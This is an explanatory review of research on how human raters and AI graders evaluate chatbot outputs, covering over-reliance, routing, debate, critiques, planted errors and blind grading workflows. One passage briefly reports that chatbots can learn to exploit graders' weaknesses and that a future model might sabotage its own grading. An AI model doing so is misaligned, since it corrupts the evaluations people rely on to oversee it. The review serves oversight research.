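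The results for giving raters evidence are encouraging but not strong. Of the nine kinds of help compared with no help, only evidence significantly raised accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine worked, there would still be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result this good. In a separate test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being at least 80% accurate. Their accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.4% with evidence, a smaller gain than in the first test and one that could be due to chance. The bonus did not stop raters who saw verdicts from relying on them too much.

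Verdicts look worse partly because raters received only the sentences that were difficult for the machine, and its verdicts on those were wrong 40% of the time. If the effects in the table stayed the same on easier sentences, verdicts with reasoning would help raters more than evidence alone once the machine was right at least 74% of the time. But above 76%, the machine would do better without the raters, so showing them the verdict would almost never be the best choice.

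### What happened when raters had practice

The study got its best result by routing the uncertain sentences to raters who saw the evidence. Their majority votes were right on 84.5% of these sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, two percentage points higher than when the same sentences went to unaided raters.

However, that comparison used unaided grades from the first wave, while the raters with evidence worked later and could include people who had taken part before. The final wave allows a fairer comparison because both groups came from the same experienced pool. Routing to unaided raters gave 90.3%, compared with 90.5% for routing to raters with evidence. Practice could therefore account for about half of the original two-point gain. The final wave had fewer grades per sentence to combine into a majority vote, which may be why the group with evidence did not match the earlier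 91.3%.

Practised raters also did worse when they saw the machine's reasoning, verdict and confidence score together. On the uncertain sentences, individuals were right 74.1% of the time unaided and 70.0% with all three. They had become better at the task while the machine had stayed the same, so following it could reduce their accuracy more. Practice may not fully explain their improvement, since weaker raters may have been less likely to return. People could also take part in more than one condition in this wave, so some unaided raters may have learned from evidence they had seen earlier.

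Choosing one form of assistance and keeping it is therefore risky. A team that tested evidence on new raters would have seen a six-point gain, but the same raters might not need the evidence a few months later.

### When confidence is a poor guide

Jain also led a follow-up with a newer model and more varied questions, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on tasks including science questions, long stories and spotting deception. On the 952 questions used to test routing, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people's majority votes 49.9%. The best routing method reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the AI alone.

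Part of the problem was that people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have reached only about 78%. The AI's confidence was also too unreliable to identify those questions. On the deception tests, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Xu and colleagues chose their thresholds on one set of questions and measured accuracy on another, which is a stricter test than the one in the earlier study.

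Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the 122 questions where the AI was least confident. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question. People's accuracy rose by 17 points where the AI was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, though the 5-point increase could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition because people with assistance did no worse than unaided people on the questions the AI got wrong.

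The other method split each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. This worked for questions with separable parts, raising accuracy by 25 points on the long stories, but it did not help on the deception tests. There, people had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini instead wrote smaller questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening.

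*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) helps explain why no routing rule works everywhere. It considers yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a well-calibrated probability, so that things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. It proves that if a rule sees only these probabilities and must never do worse than the least accurate party in any situation, it must always follow the same party, except when another is completely certain. To do better, organisers need gold labels from their own task to learn how the errors of people and machines overlap.

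With enough labelled examples, machine graders can at least set a limit on their errors. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes graders that answer only when they are confident enough to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people, and that pass difficult cases to stronger models. On a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% while grading almost 80% of the comparisons. The method guarantees only agreement with people, so if they preferred a long, confident answer with a mistake in it, the guarantee would cover that preference too.

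### Critiques

In an early OpenAI test of AI critiques, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for faults in summaries of long texts. Those who also saw up to eight critiques by a model, which they could use, edit or ignore, found about 50% more faults than those who saw none.

The researchers also used summaries in which a writer had planted a flaw, in case raters were simply accepting the model's critiques. Raters found the flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The writers of those summaries judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, almost the same as the 73% for unaided raters. But assisted raters made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

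OpenAI later trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. To create much of the training data, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The programmers then ranked critiques of that code, knowing which bugs the critiques should have caught.

The researchers compared CriticGPT with experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. When these contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone. They also reported fewer invented or trivial bugs than CriticGPT did by itself, though more than unaided contractors did. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms, and bugs that CriticGPT missed could easily go unreported.

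McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the grade. When other people regraded "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor grade only 6% of the time. The difference between these rates doesn't show how much the critiques improved people's ability to find errors, because the 24% comes only from answers where the model had reported a problem, and the reviewers may have accepted some complaints that were wrong. To separate these effects, some reviewers would have to grade the same answers without the critiques.

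A critique is also more useful when the rater can easily check it. A rater can confirm a warning about taking ibuprofen with warfarin in a minute, but checking a complaint about an unfamiliar programming library takes much longer. A rater who can't check the critique still has to decide whether to trust the AI.

### Debates

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Each system is supposed to expose the other's mistakes. Debate did not help raters in the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, but they had not trained their model to argue both sides. The debate was also twice as long as the next longest kind of help, so raters may have stopped reading it.

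Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Participants gave a first judgement, then questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued over the claim and cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With only one adviser, which argued for a randomly chosen side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

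This is a weak baseline, because the adviser was wrong about half the time. Participants were right in about 84% of sessions where it argued for the correct answer and 37% of those where it argued against it. If people responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, being right more than about 70% of the time would have been enough for it to make them more accurate than debate did. A fairer comparison would be an adviser that always gave its best answer, or letting participants search the web, as the unaided raters in the Google DeepMind study could.

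In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known topics in science and technology. They recruited similar numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, while a single adviser again brought no improvement. Discussing the debate in small groups did not raise accuracy further.

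The rise is less impressive because the initial score of 41.3% was worse than guessing. Replacing people's first answers with coin tosses would have raised the score by almost nine points. The final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance either, because with only about 90 people in the group, its margin of error is about 10 points. This experiment is weak evidence that debate helps people recognise true beliefs, though it may help them let go of false ones.

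### Should people grade what machines grade better?

Most research on people working with AI is evidence against letting them overrule a more accurate machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It compared groups' average scores using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

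Combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

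Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, but an update on generative AI found similar results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison. Leaving out the most unusual of these reduced the shortfall to −0.20. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the work, which fits the success of routing in the Google DeepMind study. That finding is exploratory, and the earlier analysis found no significant effect from dividing the work.

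The Google DeepMind figures show that letting people overrule the machine could reduce accuracy. On the 1,638 sentences where the machine was more confident, it was right about 92% of the time, compared with 87% for majority votes of unaided people. Replacing its grades with theirs would have produced nearly 90 fewer correct grades. If accuracy is all that matters, people should leave those sentences to the machine.

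The machine was more accurate than these crowdworkers, but it disagreed with the gold labels, which came from trained fact-checkers, on 12% of the sentences. The crowdworkers' lower scores are therefore an argument for using better raters as well as for using fewer. Comparing the machine with the fact-checkers would require a more reliable standard than their own votes, because wherever they were mistaken, a correct answer from the machine would be marked wrong.

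Jain and colleagues give other reasons to keep people involved. Machine graders may share weaknesses that a chatbot can learn to exploit, or a future model might deliberately sabotage its grading. A person who makes different errors can catch some of these failures, even if they make more errors overall. But chatbots can learn to exploit people's weaknesses too, as Wen and colleagues' experiment showed, so being different from the other doesn't by itself make either kind of grader safe.

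Carro and colleagues found that debates helped people more consistently than they helped AI judges, and concluded that fully automated oversight is risky. Yet when the researchers had not given them false beliefs, the five commercial models they tested scored between 79% and 96% after reading a debate, compared with 57.6% for people. An AI judge that gains nothing from a debate may still be more accurate than a person, at least on topics where it already has accurate information.

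Questions of value, such as whether a rude joke is harmful, are different because, although a machine might predict how many users would object, someone has to ask users to check the prediction. Checking doesn't require people to grade every joke, nor does it justify having them grade the warfarin answer.

A company that leaves nearly all its grading to machines still needs people to measure how often the machines are wrong. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies how an organisation can release as many AI answers as possible without expert review while keeping the error rate among those answers below a chosen limit. It derives how much expert evaluation is enough to do this and the minimum that any method needs.

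## Which changes to the workflow make raters' grades more reliable?

Organisers who want people to check a machine grader can change what raters see, when they see it and what happens after they answer. Researchers have tested some of these changes in experiments, but mostly on tasks such as reading X-rays rather than grading AI answers.

### Grading before seeing the machine's verdict

If raters have to grade an answer before they see the machine's verdict, they can't rely on the verdict instead of reading the answer. Requiring a grade first is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that interrupt a quick response so that people think before deciding. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where clinicians might use a checklist or pause before a diagnosis for the same reason.

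Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the advice at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table shows how they did at picking the ingredient.

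| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not remove it, since people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the figures, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain on questions it got wrong. If the same changes occurred with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four points. A company might still accept that loss if a missed danger did far more harm than a false alarm.

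The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple delay. Participants found these designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). Forcing was less helpful to people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. They got better at picking the ingredient when the AI was wrong, but not clearly better at the harder task of also choosing the best replacement.

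Professionals may respond differently. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's verdicts with the image, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its verdicts from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. On the findings with the most reliable gold labels, those who diagnosed first were slightly more accurate where the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and slightly less accurate where it was right (94% compared with 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain.

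Radiologists who diagnosed first took no longer, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. But they hardly used the AI afterwards. They changed only 5% of the diagnoses that differed from the AI's, and found its help useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. The order had almost no effect on findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those carefully either way.

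In one experiment, people judged more accurately when they answered before seeing an AI's incorrect assessment, but the benefit disappeared once they saw it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to read witness statements and rate a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In one case out of three, a fictitious AI contradicted the witnesses. Among people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answers. After this step, only 43% of them were right, not significantly more than the 34% among people who had seen the assessment from the start.

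Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI, and 32 chose "medium". A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave a similar result. People made better judgements before they saw the AI's mistakes, and lost that advantage afterwards.

Organisers should store the grade each rater gives before seeing the machine's verdict, and use it to evaluate the machine. If they keep only the grade given after raters see the verdict, they may lose the independent judgement. They can still show raters the verdict after storing the first grade, to find out why the two differ.

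Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people's judgements of the risk of violence among psychiatric patients. Too much interruption can also increase mental effort and worsen performance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

### Making agreement as much work as disagreement

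Many review screens let a rater accept a label with one click but require more work to reject it. Beck and colleagues found that people made fewer corrections when they had to type the right figure. Requiring a supervisor's approval only for rejections may have a similar effect. In Catalonia, for example, officials need another person's validation to change a prisoner's rating on a risk tool called RisCanvi. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time. The extra step may contribute to this low rate, but officials may also agree with the tool for other reasons.

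Organisers can make accepting and rejecting the label more equal in effort by asking every rater to copy the sentence that decided the grade. For the warfarin answer, a rater who chose "unsafe" would copy the line recommending ibuprofen. "Safe" is harder to support with one sentence, so organisers could instead ask which risks the rater looked for. Either version adds perhaps half a minute per conversation, or more than three hours over 400. Beck and colleagues showed experimentally that unequal effort matters, but they didn't test a design in which both choices took equal effort.

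A simpler change is to leave the answer blank when the screen opens. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, participants estimated how likely each finding was. Every estimate started at 0%, and about three quarters stayed there. Most findings were absent, so 0% was often reasonable, but the researchers could not tell whether a participant had decided on 0% or never considered the question. The same problem arises when a screen opens with "safe" already selected.

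### Planted errors

Organisers can test whether raters are checking labels by giving them some that are deliberately wrong. Dietz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, propose adding these "vigilance tests" to the queue and rewarding raters who catch the errors, an idea taken from security work. Planted errors may give raters a reason to look for mistakes. Feedback may also correct raters who think the labels are more reliable than they are because nobody has pointed out the mistakes.

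No one appears to have run an experiment on whether planting errors and giving raters feedback on them makes people grade AI outputs more accurately. In the closest evidence, people supervising an AI agent caught more hidden defects just after seeing it fail, but the effect seemed to fade after one successful task. If raters behave similarly, organisers would need to spread planted errors through the day instead of testing everyone in the morning.

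Real mistakes that the machine made in earlier projects would be a more realistic test than the randomly flipped labels that Dietz and colleagues suggest, because most flipped labels would be easy to spot. A rater who notices an "unsafe" label on a pancake recipe may still miss a "safe" label on the warfarin answer. Organisers should also check how often raters reject correct labels, because rewarding raters for finding errors gives them a reason to reject too many.

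Planted errors also make wrong labels more common in the queue. If a machine is wrong on 2% of 400 conversations, the rater will see eight wrong labels. Adding 20 planted ones raises the share to almost 7%, which may make raters more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work. Twenty planted errors are also too few to judge an individual rater. If a rater accepts half of them, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. The results are more useful for estimating how often a whole group accepts wrong labels. The organisers have to remove the planted items before reporting any rates.

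### Second grades and adjudication

Suppose two blind raters are each right 80% of the time, err independently and send their disagreements to an adjudicator who is right 90% of the time. Both raters are right on 64% of outputs and both are wrong on 4%. The adjudicator grades the other 32% and gets 90% of those right, so overall accuracy is about 93%. A majority vote of three raters with 80% accuracy would be right about 90% of the time. Adjudication also takes an average of 2.32 grades per output instead of three, although the adjudicator's time probably costs more.

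Adjudication works much better when raters grade without seeing the machine's labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, two raters who saw the labels would both accept a wrong one 49% of the time, and the adjudicator would never see those outputs. The procedure would correctly grade only about 47% of the outputs the machine got wrong, compared with 93% if the raters worked blind.

Adjudicators can be biased too. According to *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025), reviewers who go through each person's work separately soon form an opinion of that person. They may then miss mistakes by someone they trust and judge someone else too harshly. The guide also describes a tendency to agree with reviewers. Organisers can reduce both problems by hiding raters' names and keeping the adjudicator's view from raters until they have given their own grades. The guide offers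 these sensible precautions as practical advice, not as experimental findings.

A model can act as the second grader if the person grades first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that labelled what short texts in several languages reveal about the person speaking. Annotators saw a model's labels only after making their own, and the project then re-examined disagreements. In their original labelling of more than 10,000 texts, the annotators usually applied labels correctly but often missed about half of the cases where a label belonged. One missed case was an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian. These figures come from a subset chosen for its disagreements, so the miss rate across all the texts was probably lower.

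When the purpose is to test the machine, re-examining only the cases where it disagrees with the person can inflate its measured accuracy. Mistakes that the person and the machine share stay in the data, while some of the person's other grades change to match the machine's, so the machine's measured accuracy can only stay the same or rise. To avoid this, the organisers could also re-examine a random sample of the cases where the person and the machine agreed.

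### Accountability, time and warnings

Telling raters that someone will check their work may not help. It made no significant difference to the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested. Pilots who already felt accountable, including for how they used the automation, did better, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Scoring raters only on how often they match the gold label would reward them for accepting every label from a good machine. Supervisors can instead hold raters accountable for their process by asking how they reached a grade, for example which source they used to check a drug interaction. A supervisor might discuss five randomly chosen conversations with each rater every week, which at ten minutes per conversation would take 50 minutes per rater. Unlike an accuracy score, these discussions would also reveal unclear guidelines.

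Raters need enough time to read and check an answer, but extra time doesn't guarantee a better grade. The pathologists who had only ten seconds per image relied more on the AI, while the freelancers who spent 20 minutes researching each question became more confident even in wrong answers. Organisers could reasonably pay by the hour and set no target time for items that need research. Breaks may help with fatigue and wandering attention, but no experiment appears to have varied them for people grading AI outputs. Organisers could run one by randomly assigning shift lengths and comparing accuracy on gold-labelled items at the start and end of the day.

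Warnings are easy to add but seem to do little. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, asked six analysts to assign topics to passages from school improvement plans. Without help, the analysts agreed with a language model's topics 55% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% when they saw the model's suggestions, and was 71% when they were also warned about anchoring and told to be sceptical. The warned analysts also worked faster than the others, which does not suggest more careful checking. The study had only six analysts and 12 plans, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but its result fits Skitka's finding that a prompt to verify each directive had no effect.

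Raters can't tell from a general warning which labels are wrong. A specific one, such as "This grader often misses drug interactions", might work better, because someone reading the warfarin answer would know what to look up. To write such a warning, the organisers must already know where the machine fails, which again requires blind grades.

### Correcting the machine's grades or grading a separate set

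Laura Dietz's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* compares two common ways of combining people with a machine grader. In one, the machine grades an output and a person corrects the grade if they disagree. In the other, people grade a separate set of outputs without seeing any machine grades, and developers adjust the machine grader until its grades agree with theirs.

When people are asked to correct the machine's labels, they may approve them without examining them critically, which Dietz and colleagues call the rubber-stamp effect. The evaluation then appears to have human support but mostly repeats the machine's judgement. If the company uses the reviewed labels to improve the machine, this can reinforce its errors. For example, if a rater approves "safe" for the warfarin answer and the company adds it to the examples that guide the machine, those examples now include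 a mistake the machine was already making, apparently approved by a human.

Dietz overstates the findings of Agudo and colleagues by citing them as evidence that this arrangement usually leads to blind agreement. In their first experiment, only 17% of people accepted the wrong assessment. The wrong assessment still lowered accuracy, but mostly because people chose "medium". The experiment with the pandemic quotes is better evidence of widespread agreement with a machine, but it doesn't show how often people were wrong to agree.

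Grading a separate set first prevents anchoring on the machine's score. But Dietz argues that it leaves people without support as they try to reduce a long answer and complicated criteria to one number. Two people may understand the criteria differently or notice different parts of the answer, and no one can tell from their scores why they disagree. Dietz and colleagues call this black-box labelling. They recommend dividing a complex judgement into smaller steps and asking people to explain their reasoning at each one.

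People's criteria also change as they grade, which is called criteria drift. A rater may at first pass dangerous advice if it ends by suggesting a doctor's visit, then decide after twenty such answers that the suggestion doesn't make them safe. Grades from before and after that decision follow different standards. Grading blind doesn't prevent this, so organisers should settle the guidelines on a trial batch and then regrade that batch.

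Adjusting the machine to match the separate set can make it seem to agree with people more often than it does. Suppose developers try 20 versions of the machine's instructions on 100 graded outputs, and each version would agree with people 85% of the time in the long run. If the versions' errors were unrelated, luck alone would raise the best version's agreement on those 100 outputs to about 92%. Developers therefore need a second set of blind grades, which they use only after choosing a version.

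Dietz would rather have experts decide which pieces of information matter for each question and have a model look for them in the answers. A pharmacist could write "Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin" once, and the model could search thousands of answers for that warning. This method is less useful for dangers the pharmacist didn't foresee, so people would still need to read some answers in full.

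### Correcting a reported rate

Even a biased machine grader can help estimate how many outputs are unsafe if people grade a random sample blind. Statisticians have proposed many corrections for estimates built on model labels, as Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) note in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. One simple version is:

Corrected rate = machine's rate on all outputs + (human rate − machine's rate) on the blind sample

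Suppose the machine flags 12% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 400 of them, people flag 9% and the machine flags 11%. The corrected rate is 12% + (9% − 11%), or 10%. This is higher than the 9% people flagged because the machine flagged a smaller share of the sample than of the full set.

The margin of error depends on how often the people and the machine disagree. If *D* is the share of the sample on which they disagree, *d* is the difference between their rates and *n* is the size of the sample, the 95% margin is about:

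1.96 × √((*D* − *d*²) / *n*)

If they disagree on 6% of the sample, the margin is 1.96 × √((0.06 − 0.02²) / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. The company can report a rate of 10%, with an interval from 7.6% to 12.4%. Using only the people's grades would give a margin of about 2.8 points. In this example, the machine's grades add a modest but useful amount of precision, about as much as another 150 blind grades would.

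Showing raters the machine's verdicts would make the result look more precise but be less accurate. In the example, raters who hadn't seen the verdicts disagreed with the machine on 24 of the 400 outputs, removing 16 flags and adding eight. Suppose that, after seeing the verdicts, they removed only five flags and added three. The corrected rate would be 11.5%, and the margin of error would shrink to about 1.4 points. The resulting interval, 10.1% to 12.9%, would exclude the 10% rate obtained from blind grading.

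The correction estimates what these raters would have reported if they had graded all 10,000 outputs blind. If they routinely miss drug interactions, the corrected rate won't count them either, so it makes sense to have the best raters grade the sample. If only 1% of outputs were unsafe, a random sample of 400 would include about four unsafe ones. When harms are this rare, organisers can sample flagged outputs more heavily and weight the grades to compensate, but they still need enough unflagged outputs to find unsafe ones the machine fails to flag.

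### Would replacing raters with machines remove the problem?

Earlier grades can influence machine graders too, even though machines don't get tired or worry about a quota. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this with 192,000 evaluations by eight models from 2025 or earlier. The models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the instructions described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4.

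Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores when they saw a text's earlier failing score and an attempt number. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. The share of evaluations that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. In a closer test on one text, GPT-4.1 responded about equally to earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9, so the exact score seemed to matter less than knowing that the text had failed before. Because the models saw the attempt number along with the score, the whole effect can't be attributed to the score.

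Companies often count repeated machine grades as independent, but these were not. A grader that is told about an earlier failure could reasonably take it into account, just as a person might reasonably trust an accurate machine. The harm from seeing earlier grades was clearer in real data from a system that checked marketing messages against rules. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of another model's mistakes when it graded the messages without seeing that model's labels, and 11% when it saw them. On messages that the other model had classified correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%.

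A warning to ignore the earlier information removed the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages, but left GPT-4.1's scores on a summary about as far off as before. Asking the model to reason step by step made the shift in those scores larger. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave out earlier scores that are irrelevant to the task. This is easier with machines than with people, because organisers can start a new run without the old score but can't make a rater forget a verdict they have seen.

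Machine graders therefore need checks too. In *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), Lagonsin describes Google's advice to grade the same output several times, compare the machine's grades with experts' using chance-corrected agreement, and use at least two different models. Using two models can reveal a mistake that only one makes, but if both miss the warfarin interaction, both will grade the answer as safe.

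Calderon and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a machine can replace human annotators. The test checks whether the machine's labels are as close to the group's as a randomly chosen annotator's are. It requires at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 examples. At least one model passed on nine of their ten datasets. The test is meaningful only if the annotators work blind, and a machine that passes may still make the same mistakes they do.

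### A workflow for a safety evaluation

A company that wants to report how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10,000 conversations, and also to find examples for its developers to fix, needs a separate queue for each task. For the reported rate, it matters most that raters judge independently of the machine's flags. People searching for examples can use the flags, since their queue doesn't affect the rate.

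In the table, "direct" means that researchers changed this part of a workflow and measured the effect on grades or decisions, even if the task wasn't safety grading.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Experts draft the guidelines, try them on 50 conversations, revise them and grade the same 50 again. | Indirect. Dietz describes how criteria drift, but the remedy is untested. |
| 2. The machine grades all 10,000 conversations in new runs, with no earlier scores. | Direct, from Kapetanovic and colleagues. |
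| 3. The organisers draw 400 conversations at random, whatever the machine's verdict. | Follows from statistics. |
| 4. Two qualified raters grade each of the 400 without seeing the machine's verdict or each other's grade. | Direct for hiding the verdict, from Agudo and colleagues. The evidence from Fogliato and colleagues is weaker. |
| 5. These raters earn hourly pay, start from a blank form and give a reason for every grade. | Mostly indirect. Beck and colleagues tested unequal effort, but not this combination. |
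| 6. An adjudicator settles disagreements without seeing names or the machine's verdict. | Indirect. |
| 7. The organisers use the 400 final grades to correct the machine's rate, and report the margin of error. | Follows from statistics, if the sample is random and the grades are sound. |
| 8. Other raters look for faults among the flagged conversations, with quotations from sources but no verdict. | Direct but modest, from fact-checking. |
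| 9. The organisers plant some of the machine's past mistakes in the second queue and tell raters afterwards which ones they missed. | None yet. Dietz and colleagues propose the planted errors. |

The company should also publish how it tested the machine grader and the limits of those tests, as *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends. For this evaluation, that includes the grader's version, what raters could see when they graded, and how often the blind raters disagreed with the grader. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether "reviewed by humans" means 400 independent judgements or 10,000 quick approvals.

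At five minutes per grade, the 800 blind grades would take about 67 hours. If raters disagreed on a tenth of the sample and the adjudicator spent 15 minutes on each case, that would add ten hours. Checking the 1,200 conversations the machine flagged would add another 100 hours, or less if the developers only needed enough examples to start fixing the problem. Reading all 10,000 conversations once at the same pace would take more than 830 hours.

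If the company can't do all this, it can use a smaller sample, but it should keep the grades blind. With 200 conversations instead of 400, the margin of error would grow from about 2.4 points to 3.4, and the company could report that. If it saved the same time by letting raters start from the machine's verdicts, the margin would probably shrink, but no one could tell from the results that the verdicts had introduced errors into the grades.
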